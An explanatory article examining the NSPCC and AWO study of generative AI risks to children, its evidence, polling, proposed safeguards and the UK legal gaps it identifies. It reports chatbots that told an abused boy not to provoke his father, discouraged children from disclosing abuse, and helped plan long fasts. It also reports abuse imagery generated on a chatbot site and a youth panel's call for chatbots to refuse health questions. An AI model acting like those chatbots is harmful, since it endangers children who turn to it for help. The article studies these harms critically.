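# The NSPCC and AWO study of generative AI and children's safety (2025)

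## How the study was commissioned, carried out and published

*Viewing Generative AI and children's safety in the round* (2025) is a policy paper by the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British charity. In it, the charity identified seven risks that generative AI poses to children and 27 possible solutions, and asked the UK government to impose a statutory duty of care on the companies that make the technology. Such a duty would legally require them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a regulator or a court could enforce it.

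Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new content. The NSPCC took its definition from a 2024 UK government framework and gave images and text as examples. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that works against sexual imagery of children online, adds video and audio in its guidance for professionals, since an offender can fake a voice or a moving face as well as a photograph. Grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse or exploit them. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images, real or fabricated, usually for money or more images. Child sexual abuse material is illegal sexual imagery of children, including imagery that someone has made or altered with AI. According to CEOP Education's *AI-CSAM*, a guide for parents, this includes a nude picture produced from an ordinary family photograph of a child.

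### Why the NSPCC took up the subject

The NSPCC is about 140 years old, its chief executive, Chris Sherwood, told The Independent in March 2025. It runs Childline, which offers under-18s free, confidential counselling by telephone or online chat. Children had been raising AI with Childline since as early as 2019, three years before ChatGPT launched, according to *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* (2025), the charity's press release on the paper.

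In January 2024, the NSPCC's *New partnership as young people contact Childline about AI related sexual abuse* (2024) described these contacts more fully. Most concerned AI-generated sexual images or videos of children, or threats to make such images for blackmail. Most of the children were victims, though some had sent fake images they had made themselves. A few children mentioned ChatGPT, usually because they wanted information or reassurance about something they had seen online. The apps that came up in the sessions were mostly familiar chat and picture-sharing apps, including Snapchat, Instagram and WhatsApp.

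The contacts gave the NSPCC a reason to look further, although it called the numbers "still relatively low" and withheld them to protect the children's confidentiality. Magzter's *AI abuse 'a bigger danger to children than social media'*, the print version of the Independent interview, later reported 178 counselling sessions in the previous year that mentioned AI-related phrases. The NSPCC told its supporters in a leaflet, *January Thank You 2025 SMS#1* (2025), that Childline had delivered almost 188,000 sessions in a year. The two years may not coincide exactly, but the AI-related sessions were around one in a thousand. They include sessions where children mentioned AI while talking about school or their mental health. A low count also does not prove that the harm is rare, because children often tell nobody about sexual blackmail.

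The January 2024 announcement also launched a partnership with Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy organisation that publishes safety ratings of AI systems. The partners planned digital literacy lessons for British schools and a joint approach to research on generative AI and children. Sir Peter Wanless, then the NSPCC's chief executive, was already saying that the risk from unregulated AI was far too high. He also recalled the charity's part in helping to secure the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law under which Ofcom regulates online services. The NSPCC was therefore already campaigning, with a settled view of the danger, a year before its paper appeared.

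The NSPCC hired AWO to do the expert research. The European Data Protection Supervisor's biography of AWO's co-founder, *Mathias Vermeulen*, describes AWO as a law firm and strategy consultancy that advises NGOs, companies and governments on platform regulation, AI and data protection. When AWO launched, the philanthropic funder Luminate presented it in *Introducing a new data rights agency* as an agency that would bring legal claims over the misuse of data, challenge government policies and carry out policy research. This background in law and public policy is better suited to finding remedies than to measuring harm.

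According to Botton, Harrington and colleagues in *Generative AI and Child Safety*, the NSPCC worried that the risks would grow as the tools became more powerful and more embedded in everyday services, and that British and European legislation was falling behind. It asked AWO to consult specialists in AI and in child safety about the risks, how they were likely to develop, and existing or possible measures to reduce them. The paper calls for legislation, but the NSPCC already believed the law was falling behind when it commissioned the research, and that belief was part of its reason for doing so.

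### The NSPCC paper and the AWO report

AWO's findings appeared in two documents. The NSPCC wrote the January 2025 paper, which presented AWO's research alongside young people's views, material from Childline, and the NSPCC's own recommendations to government and industry. AWO's fuller account, *Generative AI and Child Safety*, has six named authors: Nick Botton, Esme Harrington, Mathias Vermeulen, Toni Bunton-Douglas, Lewis Keller and Eleni Romanou.

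The AWO report came out more than a year after the paper. The NSPCC dates it to 2026. In an item dated 12 March 2026, Wokingham Borough Council's *Safeguarding Updates* (2026), a child protection news bulletin, lists it as a new report that supplements the 2025 one.

The NSPCC contributed to the confusion. It offers both documents for download on one web page, under the title of its own paper and the date January 2025. Its earlier press release introduced AWO's research and, in the next sentence, called "the research" by that same title. Writers in 2025 who cited "the AWO report" were probably using the NSPCC paper.

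The AWO report sets out the expert findings in more detail than the NSPCC paper and deals mainly with mitigations, meaning measures that might reduce a risk. The NSPCC directs readers to the AWO report for the full framework of solutions. For more than thirteen months, however, the public had only the charity's demands and a digest of the expert evidence, without AWO's longer account of it. The report's 2026 date can also make the evidence seem more recent than it is, which matters in a field that changes quickly. AWO had done the research behind the NSPCC paper before January 2025.

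### What the researchers did

For its part of the study, AWO held two phases of qualitative interviews and a workshop. Qualitative interviews are fairly open conversations in which the researcher tries to learn how someone understands a problem, rather than tallying answers to fixed questions. AWO consulted people from child safety, companies that develop generative AI, policymaking and other sectors. This mix makes sense because a child protection specialist may know how offenders approach children but have little idea whether a developer could block the tool they use, while the developer may never have dealt with a case.

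The NSPCC's summary of the method omits the number of experts and the dates of the interviews, and does not explain how the two phases differed. Readers cannot tell from the summary whether a given risk came up in most of the interviews or only one, or whether the developers disputed what the child safety specialists proposed.

The young people came from Voice of Online Youth, a group aged 13 to 17 that helps to advise the NSPCC and the wider online safety sector, according to the charity's podcast. Eleven of its members, aged 13 to 16, formed the panel. The charity asked them what they thought about the risks of generative AI and who was responsible for dealing with those risks. In *Our Manifesto for Change*, Voice of Online Youth introduced itself as 14 people who would press their priorities on decision makers with the NSPCC's support. Teenagers who do this have thought about online safety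 more than most of their classmates, and have done much of that thinking with the charity. Comments from such a small and unusual group can show what a well-informed teenager finds worrying or unfair, but not what British teenagers in general believe.

Another drawback of group discussion is that children may not bring up sexual harm. *Launch of Our New Report*, by Terre des Hommes Netherlands, another children's charity, noted that children discussing AI did not emphasise sexual exploitation as heavily as the existing literature does. Those risks were not always foremost in their minds, and some seemed hard for them to discuss in a group. Researchers could therefore conclude little if a panel did not mention sexual harm.

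The charity took the remaining material from Childline's records, selecting what it considered relevant. It acknowledges that the "snapshots" of children's words it prints are based on real users of the service but are not necessarily direct quotations. Researchers could therefore use them to illustrate a kind of case, but not as transcripts.

### What such a design can establish

Researchers can use these methods to find out what kinds of harm exist and how they come about. A single well-attested case is enough to show that a kind of harm occurs, and people who handle such cases are the right people to ask. Botton and colleagues distinguish several routes to harm: a child may consume AI-generated content, create it, appear in a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person) or be targeted by someone who uses the technology maliciously. The charity's paper uses the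 same division in its executive summary, which First Response Training quotes in *Calls for child safety checks on generative AI products*. These distinctions are useful for designing safeguards, because a filter on what a chatbot tells a child does not stop a stranger from altering that child's photograph. Interviews are also a reasonable way to collect possible remedies, although an expert's belief that a remedy would work is much weaker evidence than a trial of it.

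The NSPCC's study cannot show how common each harm is or rank the seven risks by the number of children affected. That would require asking a large, representative sample of children the same questions, and the study had no such sample. The research network EU Kids Online worked on that scale for its study of children aged 9 to 16 in 20 European countries. The LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) calls that study the first large-scale comparative evidence on how children in those countries use generative AI.

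Press reports sometimes claimed more than the study's interviews could support. In *NSPCC Warns of GenAI’s Growing Risk to UK Children*, for the technology news site DIGIT, Tom Quinn wrote that the research showed malicious actors "routinely" using generative AI to make their own photographs look younger so they could pose as children. Interviews can support the claim that offenders do this, but showing that they do it routinely would need other evidence.

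The NSPCC built in one safeguard against overstatement by asking AWO to identify both "evidenced and hypothetical risks", a phrase that appears in a footnote to the press release. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a risk is evidenced when someone can point to cases of it, and hypothetical when the technology makes it possible or likely but there are no known cases. With an evidenced risk, the dispute is about how to stop something that is already hurting children. Action on a hypothetical risk is a precaution, so the case for it depends on how plausible the forecast is and what drawbacks the precaution would have. Forecasting was part of AWO's brief, and Quinn quotes the NSPCC paper's prediction that "new risks will emerge" unless companies adopt rigorous safety measures. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about the future that interviews could not confirm.

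The main text of the NSPCC press release does not keep this distinction. It lists all seven risks together, from grooming to harmful advertisements and recommendations, without showing which rest on known cases or how firmly. The charity does say that people are currently using generative AI to make sexual abuse images of children, to commit sextortion and to groom. This implies that it has evidence of all three uses, and Childline's contacts support at least the claims about images and blackmail. The other risks in the list may not have equal backing.

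### The opinion poll

Alongside the paper, the NSPCC released a poll that was not part of AWO's research. The polling company Savanta conducted it online between 22 and 30 June 2024, questioning 3,356 people aged 18 and over across the UK. Of these, 89% had some level of concern that "this type of technology may be unsafe for children", and 78% said they would prefer safety checks on new generative AI products, even if the checks caused delays, to a speedy roll-out without them.

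Neither result is surprising, largely because of how the questions were worded. "Some level of concern" groups people who are slightly uneasy with people who are alarmed, and it is easy to agree that a new technology "may" be unsafe. The other question offered a choice between checks with a possible delay and speed with no checks. It left out how long the delay might be, who would do the checking and what would happen to a product that failed. Few people would choose "no checks" on those terms. The charity's own account is also slightly inconsistent, with "child safety checks" in the headline but only "safety checks" in the description of the answers.

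The responses suggest that in mid-2024 most British adults felt some unease about generative AI and children and did not put speed first. The NSPCC used this result to support its call for legislation, and the two are at least compatible. But the published questions did not mention a statutory duty of care, and a respondent who wanted companies to run their own voluntary checks could have given the majority answer to both questions.

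Sampling error is a lesser worry, because with 3,356 respondents chance alone would move the 78% by about one and a half percentage points either way, if the sample were random. An online poll is not quite random, so pollsters weight it, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. Savanta weighted this poll by region and gender. For a later NSPCC poll, Savanta (2025) also weighted by age, social grade, ethnicity and disability. Age might matter most, if older and younger adults feel differently about AI. The charity also issued separate figures for Scotland, reported in NEN's *Over three quarters of people in Scotland want child safety checks*, where 86% were concerned and 77% supported checks. Those figures come from only 217 people, which gives a margin of around five points, so the small differences from the UK figures are not meaningful.

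Journalists described the poll inaccurately in two ways. LBC (2025) attributed the 89% to a "new study commissioned by the NSPCC", as if the number had come from the research on risks. MadeForMums' *Over half of children use AI* cited polling of over 3,300 adults but, in the same sentence, attributed the result to nearly nine in ten parents. The NSPCC had described the respondents only as people aged 18 and over, many of whom will have had no children at home. In a separate poll for the NSPCC, Savanta (2024) interviewed 2,016 parents between 19 December 2023 and 4 January 2024, and labelled them as parents.

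## The seven risks and what young people said

The NSPCC's seven risks are grooming, sexual harassment, bullying, extortion for money, child sexual abuse material, harmful content, and harmful advertisements or recommendations. The charity does not say in its public summaries which of these are evidenced and which are hypothetical, so the best guide is what it describes as already happening. On the web page for its paper, the NSPCC writes that people are using generative AI to "bully, sexually harass, groom, extort, and mislead children", and that many people already know about the harm from AI-generated abuse material. If "mislead" refers to harmful content, the charity describes every risk as already happening except harmful advertisements or recommendations.

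### Grooming, harassment and bullying

According to Quinn's account of the NSPCC paper, offenders now change their apparent age or gender in their own photographs and use AI-generated voice and video to keep posing as a friend or romantic partner. Fraudsters do much the same to adults in romance scams. The danger that the supposed friend means to abuse or exploit the child is not new, and an adult could always pretend online to be fourteen by using somebody else's photograph. But a suspicious child could ask for another picture or suggest a video call, and those checks are now much less reliable.

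Quinn adds that children as well as adults have created these false personas. How often either group does so is unknown. The closest Childline figure is 2,444 counselling sessions about online sexual abuse and exploitation in the year to March 2026, reported in the NSPCC's *Childline counselling sessions about online child sexual abuse rise by 36%* (2026). The charity did not count sessions involving AI separately, so we can't tell whether AI contributed to the rise.

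Sexual harassment with generative AI mostly involves fake nudes, and the perpetrator may well be another child. Internet Matters (2024), a British online safety charity, lists three ways these images affect children: abuse by other children, adult offenders' networks and sextortion. People have circulated deepfake nudes since at least 2017, at first largely of famous women. Generative AI made it possible to create them in a few clicks, and ordinary people, mostly girls and women, became targets.

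A 15-year-old girl told Childline that a stranger had made fake nudes of her, probably from her Instagram pictures, that showed her face and had her room in the background. She was afraid that her parents would see them and not believe they were fake. The NSPCC printed her case in Voice of Online Youth's *Our Manifesto for Change*. The group also cites an Internet Matters finding that 55% of teenagers think it would be worse to have a deepfake nude of them made and shared than a real one. The girl's fear suggests one reason, which is that she would have to prove she had never posed for the picture.

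Bullying overlaps with harassment, but the fabricated image need not be sexual. In another case in the manifesto, a group of boys at school had made a deepfake video of a child saying "I'm gay", along with fake screenshots of chats. Before this technology existed, the boys would have had to spread a rumour, which classmates could doubt. Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, described the same kind of bullying in *Criminals using AI images to extort children, new NSPCC chief says* (Bancroft, 2025). A teenager called Will, speaking for Voice of Online Youth on the charity's podcast (NSPCC Learning, 2025), said that friends see the image and wonder why the person in it is behaving like that. These accounts are enough to show that the risk is real, though they cover only a handful of cases.

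### Extortion and the boy who owed £50

Blackmailers can now fabricate a sexual image of a child from an ordinary photograph. Previously they needed a real sexual image, which they usually had to coax out of the child or steal. Sherwood told Bancroft about a 16-year-old boy whose blackmailer had put his face on a naked body and wanted £200 to keep the image private. The standard warning against sending intimate pictures does not cover this case, because a teenager who has never sent one can still become a victim. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), older teenagers are the most likely to report sexually coerced extortion through Report Remove, a tool it runs with the NSPCC. Those reports cover extortion with both real and fabricated pictures.

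In the case that the NSPCC chose for its press release, a 14-year-old boy was chatting online to a girl who asked him for pictures. He did not want to reveal who he was, so he sent her an image of a friend's face on an AI-generated body. She put the face on a naked body and threatened to post the result unless he paid her £50. He had no way to send money online, felt ashamed and could not bring himself to tell his parents.

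The case is most obviously financially motivated extortion, but it could fall under five of the seven categories. Assuming the friend is about the boy's age, the image is a sexual picture of a child and so counts as abuse material. If the blackmailer posts it, the friend may face harassment and bullying at school. The request for pictures could also have been the start of grooming, since the boy had only the other person's word that she was a girl. Because one case can fall under several categories, adding up the cases in each could count the same child more than once.

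This case also has two victims: the boy, who rang Childline, and his friend, whose face is in the picture and who may know nothing about it. The boy made the first fake himself, which helps to explain why he was so ashamed. In AWO's terms, he both created AI content and became a target of it, while his friend is the child who appears in it. If a school dealt with him only as the maker of a fake image, it would miss the fact that he was blackmailed.

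### Abuse material and its numbers

The people who make and share AI-generated abuse material are mainly adult offenders, though Childline's early contacts showed that some children make it too. Offenders no longer need access to a child or to somebody else's recordings of abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that the material still often involves real children, because offenders make it of children whom nobody had abused before, make new images of known survivors, and use it to groom, coerce and extort. The paper is responding to the claim that synthetic material is less harmful because nobody was abused in making it. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the IWF adds the normalisation of sexual violence against children and what it calls operational harm. For instance, an investigator who cannot tell a synthetic image from a photograph may spend days looking for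 a child who does not exist.

This risk has the best data of the seven. The Next Web's *UK parents warned against posting children’s photos publicly* reports that the IWF found 8,029 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,440. If the total includes the videos, as the wording implies, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material*, citing the IWF's 2026 research, reports that 65% of the videos fell into Category A, the most severe class.

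These figures count only what analysts found, which depends on where they looked. Bancroft mentions an earlier IWF search that found 3,152 AI abuse images on a single dark web forum in one month, a large number compared with an annual total of 8,029. The true quantity must be higher than the count, perhaps much higher. The figures also don't show how many children appear in the images or how many of them live in Britain. Even so, a change in search effort alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump in video, and the increase bears out the NSPCC's forecast in January 2025 that the risks would continue to "proliferate and evolve".

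Such material has since appeared on chatbots too. According to the IWF's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, the foundation's analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse material from one site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. The number is small, but the reports link two of the NSPCC's categories that might otherwise seem to have little in common.

### Harmful content, with no abuser involved

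A 12-year-old girl asked Childline how accurate ChatGPT was. She had been asking it questions, and after reading in its replies that she might have anxiety or depression, she started to think that she might. She was using a popular product in an ordinary way. Nobody had targeted her, so unlike in the case of the boy blackmailed for £50, the police had no one to look for.

She may not have come to harm, since some 12-year-olds do have anxiety or depression and she sensibly checked with a person. But generative AI changed the form of the answer. A search engine would have given her a list of pages about symptoms and left her to decide whether any applied to her. The chatbot gave her a conclusion about herself, without an examination and without anyone noticing how she took it. Will complained on the podcast that chatbots present nearly everything as fact. Another member, Zara, pointed out that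 ChatGPT's warning about mistakes was in tiny print.

Later cases are clearer. *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI* (2026), Sherwood's article for The House, a magazine about Parliament, describes a 16-year-old boy whose father shouted at him and kicked him. The boy asked an AI system for advice, and it told him to stay calm and not provoke his father. Sherwood called the answer "dangerous and wrong", which seems right, because the boy needed someone to tell him that he was being abused and where to get help.

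According to Quinn's summary of the paper, the NSPCC's harmful content category includes false information in children's social feeds, violent or disturbing images, and chatbots that steer children towards eating disorders or self-harm. The people responsible range from propagandists to children who share a shocking picture for a laugh. In the chatbot cases, the only obvious candidate is the company that runs the service. Evidence for one part of the category does not establish the rest. The Childline cases support the claim about bad advice, but they do not show how much AI-made disinformation children see, or whether it hurts them more than disinformation made without AI.

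Of the seven risks, harmful advertisements and recommendations have the least evidence behind them. The harm would come from advertisers, influencers and the platforms that choose what to show, and would likely be to a child's self-esteem or judgement. But platforms were recommending videos, and companies were selling skin cream to insecure teenagers, well before generative AI. Voice of Online Youth gives the clearest account of what is new. Its members say in the manifesto that AI lets advertisers promote poor products quickly and cheaply, flood a feed with material, and use sexual images in adverts for games. These are credible observations from people who see the adverts, but they don't show that AI-made advertising in particular has harmed children. Until someone produces that evidence, this risk is best treated as hypothetical.

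### What the panel said

The NSPCC's public material prominently features two comments from its young advisers. A participant quoted on the paper's web page said that "everyone has to become more aware" of generative AI and its harmful impact. In the press release, a member of Voice of Online Youth said that many of the problems could potentially be solved if the information that technology companies and inventors give to the systems was "filtered and known to be correct". This second comment places the main responsibility on the people who build the systems, rather than on everyone.

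The group's manifesto, which it began developing in April 2024, is much firmer on responsibility. One member called self-regulation by AI companies "categorically impossible" because the companies would chase revenue. Another compared AI with driving, where society relies on tests and rules instead of trusting people to be careful. The members want designers to take more responsibility for preventing abuse, and chatbots to refuse health questions like the 12-year-old girl's and send young people to a doctor or the NHS.

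Filtering training data is sensible, but it would solve less than the panel member hoped. Removing abuse images, as the NSPCC also proposes, could make it harder for a model to produce more of them. Checking the data for accuracy, which is a separate task, would not help the boy facing a £50 demand, because a blackmailer doesn't need a model that gets facts wrong. It might not have helped the girl either, because a model trained only on accurate medical text could still draw a hasty conclusion from very little information about a child.

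Teenagers' accounts of using these systems probably deserve more weight than their theories about how the systems work. On the podcast, Zara suggested that ChatGPT might now say one plus one is three because so many people had told it so. That explanation is doubtful. But she also described how people read the box at the top of a search page and never check it. A panel can supply this kind of observation, which a developer might not think of.

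A panel of 11 cannot show how the risks compare in size, and wider research with groups of children can have the same problem. For its 2026 study, Terre des Hommes Netherlands reviewed 47 sources, interviewed six technical experts and worked with children in Cambodia, Nepal, the Philippines and Kenya, and with young people displaced from Ukraine to Poland and Slovakia. The children put less stress on sexual exploitation than the literature does. A child who has been blackmailed over a nude image is unlikely to mention it in front of other teenagers and a charity worker, so the gap does not necessarily mean that adults exaggerate the risk.

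Young people's answers change when someone asks them directly. Will Gardner, a director of the UK Safer Internet Centre, told LBC that 60% of children aged 8 to 17 worry about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. The Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026) surveyed 2,018 people in that age group, nearly two hundred times as many as sat on the NSPCC's panel. A survey like this can show how common a worry is, which the panel could not, but it doesn't show what proportion of children have had such a picture made of them, which is presumably much smaller.

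### Chatbots and companionship since the study

After counting 178 counselling sessions that mentioned AI in one year, Childline counted 367 between April and September 2025 alone, more than four times as many as in the same months of 2024 (Martin, 2026, *Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support*). Childline held 162,018 sessions of all kinds in 2024–25 (New Statesman, 2026). If it stayed about as busy, AI came up in roughly one session in 220 in those six months, still well under 1%.

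The content of the sessions may matter more than their number. Quinn said many of the early contacts about AI involved fabricated sexual images or threats to make them. By 2025, over half of the sessions (191 of 367) were about wellbeing, including using chatbots for emotional support. Children described asking AI to rate their looks, "diagnose" eating disorders and plan long fasts. Some chatbots had discouraged children from telling a safe adult about abuse.

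Mental and emotional health problems were no more common in Childline sessions that mentioned AI than in Childline's support overall, so the figures don't show that AI is driving a mental health crisis among callers. These problems were the subject of 191 of the 367 sessions that mentioned AI, or 52%, and the NSPCC says that 52% of all Childline's support in 2024–25 went to children with such problems. Sessions that mention AI have come to resemble Childline sessions in general. The most likely explanation is that chatbots have become an ordinary part of children's lives, so children mention them when talking about all kinds of problems.

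Surveys of use are consistent with this. In July 2025, Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) described children turning to chatbots for information, advice and companionship. Of the 1,000 children surveyed, 64% used chatbots, and 35% of those users said it was like talking to a friend, so more than one in five of all the children surveyed felt this way. In November 2026, Ofcom put use among UK children at eight in ten. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) dates that research to 24 November and describes how a homework question can turn into a conversation about a problem with a friend. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, but most children were clearly using chatbots by the end of 2026.

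The surveys now give a good measure of children's exposure to chatbots, but high use does not in itself show harm. Internet Matters itself says that the long-term effects on children's development and wellbeing are unknown. There is no comparable measure of exposure to AI-assisted grooming, bullying or financial extortion, where the evidence still comes from individual cases, and even cases are hard to find for AI-made advertising.

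The 2025 study's coverage of companionship looks thin. None of its seven risks is emotional reliance on a chatbot, and chatbots appear in the press release only as a source of misinformation or harmful advice. A child could become dependent on a chatbot that never gave a wrong answer, and the harmful content category would not cover this. The omission is a little surprising because there were already signs of the problem. American families had sued over Character.AI's chatbots in 2024, and the Childline sessions behind the figure of 178 included references to AI therapists and AI role play.

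The NSPCC's own young advisers also warned in the manifesto that AI can create "a false sense of friendship and reliance", and one worried that people were talking to chatbots instead of to real friends or therapists. Young people at the government's consultation events often raised chatbots too, according to *Children's wellbeing online*. The charity has since moved closer to their view. Lewis Keller, an NSPCC policy officer named on the AWO report, told Martin in 2026 that the charity's priority was to have personalised encounters with AI chatbots "removed for child users".

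## The proposed safeguards and the call for a duty of care

In January 2025, before the demand to take personalised chatbots away from children, the NSPCC proposed a broader set of 27 solutions, made up of technical, educational, legislative and policy changes. It presented these as the solutions already available and wanted them to serve "as a baseline" while people developed more and better ones.

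The four types overlap. Testing a model is technical work, but a rule that companies must test is legislation. Sorting safeguards by when they act is more practical, because it settles who has to do the work. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the American non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, sorts measures against sexual abuse this way, into those for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. In comments to a US standards agency, the two non-profits listed the businesses that can act: AI developers and providers, sites that host data, social platforms and search engines. The NSPCC's seven risks go beyond sexual abuse, so schools and parents belong on the list as well.

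| Stage | Example of a safeguard | Main type | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove known abuse images before training | Technical | Developers and dataset hosts |
| Testing before release | Assess how the model could harm a child | Technical, or legislative if the law demands it | Developers |
| The product | Filter harmful answers and monitor use | Technical and policy | The company running the chatbot or app |
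| The platform | Take down fake nudes and hide the tools that make them | Technical and policy | Social media companies and search engines |
| The child's surroundings | Teach children about deepfakes | Educational | Schools, parents and government |

The NSPCC's press release proposes the training data and testing measures. The other examples come from government guidance and other charities.

### Removing abuse material from training data

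An image model learns patterns from a very large collection of pictures, and if the collection includes abuse images, the model can learn from those too. Developers can search for known abuse images with hashes, short codes that identify files. They compute a hash for each picture, compare it with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images, and delete any match. According to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the foundation has a list of over three million hashes and also supplies lists of web addresses that developers can block.

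Large companies can evidently do this. Google says that it filters abuse material at several stages of data preparation, including for Gemma, its family of freely downloadable models, though outsiders would struggle to check this. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Stephen Almond (2024), a director at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported "a serious lack of transparency" about training data across the industry. The regulator had just finished a consultation that received more than 200 responses.

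Using hashes to remove abuse images from training data would mostly help with only one of the seven risks, abuse material. Even that protection would be partial, because hashes catch only images that have already been identified, and a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and lawful adult pornography may be able to combine the two. The blackmailer who wanted £50 from a 14-year-old boy needed only a face and a naked body to make the fake, so cleaner data might not have prevented it. Cleaner data would also do nothing about false personas in grooming, non-sexual bullying, bad advice or advertising.

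### Assessing a model before release

A risk assessment can cover more, because the assessor may look for any of the seven risks. Testers imitate both offenders and ordinary children. For example, they might ask for a sexual image in indirect language, or pose as a 12-year-old who thinks she has anxiety. The developer then changes the model or the product around it and tests again.

In January 2025 the law was an obstacle to the most important of these tests. RLB Safeguarding's *New Law to Tackle AI-Child Abuse Images at Source* explains that creating or holding synthetic abuse material carried criminal liability, even for safety testing. A developer could check whether a model refused a request but could not find out, without legal risk, what happened when it failed to refuse. Parliament has since provided for authorised testing, though the IWF points out that permitting tests "is not the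 same as requiring them".

Even a thorough assessment will not prevent all misuse. An offender can make his own photograph look younger with a feature that film-makers and teenagers also use, and the resulting picture looks harmless. The company also has to act on the assessment, and it may have a strong commercial reason to release the model anyway.

### Safeguards in products, on platforms and at school

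The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, which sets product safety expectations for suppliers to schools and colleges in England, covers filtering, monitoring and reporting, and design and testing. Safeguards like these address harmful content most directly. For instance, a chatbot could send a child with a health question to a doctor, as the NSPCC's young advisers wanted.

A crude filter could also do harm, though. Blocking a question is easier than building a system that answers it well, but a flat refusal would have helped the 16-year-old whose father kicked him little more than the bad advice he got.

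To protect children from fake images that other people make of them, Internet Matters wants search engines to remove services that make deepfake nudes from their results, and social platforms to invest in reporting, moderation and detection. Hiding the tools would probably deter a curious classmate more than a committed offender. It would mainly help girls, since 99% of nude deepfakes feature girls and women, according to Internet Matters (2024). Faster removal limits harassment and bullying once a picture has been posted, but it does less against extortion, where the blackmailer is threatening to post a picture that is not yet online.

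Internet Matters also wants the national curriculum to teach children to identify deepfakes. Lessons could at least tell children where to report harm involving AI, which they told Terre des Hommes Netherlands they often would not know. Education seems most useful against misinformation and bad advice, where the child has a decision to make, but it offers little protection to a girl whose picture a stranger takes from Instagram.

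### The four recommendations

The NSPCC called for four "urgent actions". Companies should adopt a duty of care for children's safety. Parliament should put a duty of care into law. Those who design and deploy generative AI should take account of children's needs and experiences. And government, academia and regulators should invest in research on the risks. Such research would help to measure how common the risks are, which the charity's own study does not do.

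The two duties of care differ in who acts and in what happens if nobody does, although the press release lists all four actions as "needed by the government". Under the voluntary duty, a company decides to put children's safety into the design of its products. Quinn says the NSPCC had in mind proper governance of training data, transparency about how companies use it, and audits and risk assessments alongside child safety experts. A company that changes its mind may damage its reputation somewhat. Under the statutory duty, Parliament sets the obligation and a regulator can enforce it against a company that never agreed to it.

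In April 2024, before the NSPCC made its proposals, several influential AI developers made voluntary commitments to Thorn and All Tech Is Human on preventing AI-generated abuse material and other sexual harms to children. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) gave the first annual update on their progress. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) set out the company's proposals for strengthening child protection in the United States. These efforts are worthwhile, but they concentrate on sexual exploitation and have much less bearing on a chatbot's medical advice, a deepfake of a boy saying "I'm gay" or a feed full of bad adverts.

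### What a statutory duty of care would mean

A statutory duty of care requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. British employers already owe a similar duty to their staff under health and safety law. An employer breaches that duty if it misses dangers it should have seen or fails to do what is reasonably practicable about them, so an injury does not by itself mean that the employer broke the law.

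For generative AI, the duty would require a company to work out how its system could harm children, take steps proportionate to the danger, and keep checking after release. It would not require the company to adopt a fixed list of 27 measures. This fits with the NSPCC calling its list a baseline, since the standard of reasonable care would rise as better safeguards appeared.

The case for imposing the duty has four premises: the harms are foreseeable, developers can reduce them by design, self-regulation failed with social media, and existing law leaves gaps.

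It is hard to dispute that developers could foresee the harm from fabricated sexual images, because children had been contacting Childline about AI since 2019. Foreseeability is harder to argue for AI-made advertising. Nobody has yet shown that it causes harm, and a court might be reluctant to blame a developer for failing to foresee it.

Developers can reduce some of the harms through design, for example with hash matching and refusals. Other harms depend on what users do with innocent-looking output, and a developer can do much less about those than a platform or a school can.

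The appeal to social media is an argument by analogy. Sherwood blamed unregulated platforms for "appalling harms that could have been prevented", and told The Independent that the country had acted too late. AI companies face similar commercial pressure to release products quickly and keep people using them. But they made their child safety commitments fairly early, and we can't infer from the analogy whether they will keep them. Evidence about AI companies themselves is more persuasive. The IWF (2026) has seen some services launch generative AI tools without adequate safeguards. A voluntary scheme can do little about those services, even if its own members behave well.

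### What the Online Safety Act covered in January 2025

The claim about gaps is the easiest of the four to test. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly with social media and search engines in mind, and the Act did not regulate generative AI as such. According to an answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a generative AI service came under the Act if it let users share content with one another, was a search service, or published pornography.

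For most apps, whether the Act applies depends on whether users can share content. If a user makes an image with an AI tool and posts it where other users can see it, the Act treats it much like any other post. A site where people build chatbot characters for others to talk to would normally come under the Act for the same reason. A chatbot that searches the web could count as a search service. A publisher of AI-generated pornography had to keep children from viewing it, but this duty did not protect children whose faces appeared in the images.

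If a 12-year-old girl had told a plain one-to-one chatbot how she was feeling and it had replied that she might have anxiety, the Act would have placed no duty on the company to consider how that reply might affect a child. The exchange would not have been user-to-user sharing because no other user could see it, the chatbot would not have been a search service because it composed its answer from its model without looking at any website, and the answer was not pornography. The Act would have covered a social media site where she read the same words in another user's post. In January 2025 most of that protection was not yet in force, because the duties on illegal content took effect in March and the main child safety duties in July.

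The law had a similar gap for image tools. Making a sexual image of a child was already a crime, but Internet Matters noted in October 2024 that the models people used to make such images were neither illegal nor covered by the Act. Someone who built a model for that purpose might therefore have broken no law.

Ministers did not accept that AI was unregulated. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Feryal Clark replied to a question about the NSPCC paper that "in-scope services" must remove illegal content and keep children from harmful content, including AI-generated content. This was correct, but these duties do not help a child whose chatbot is out of scope. Narayan added that the UK regulates AI at the point of use, through data protection, competition, equality and other law. Data protection law could govern what a chatbot company does with a child's messages, but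 it is not designed to assess whether the chatbot's replies are good for the child.

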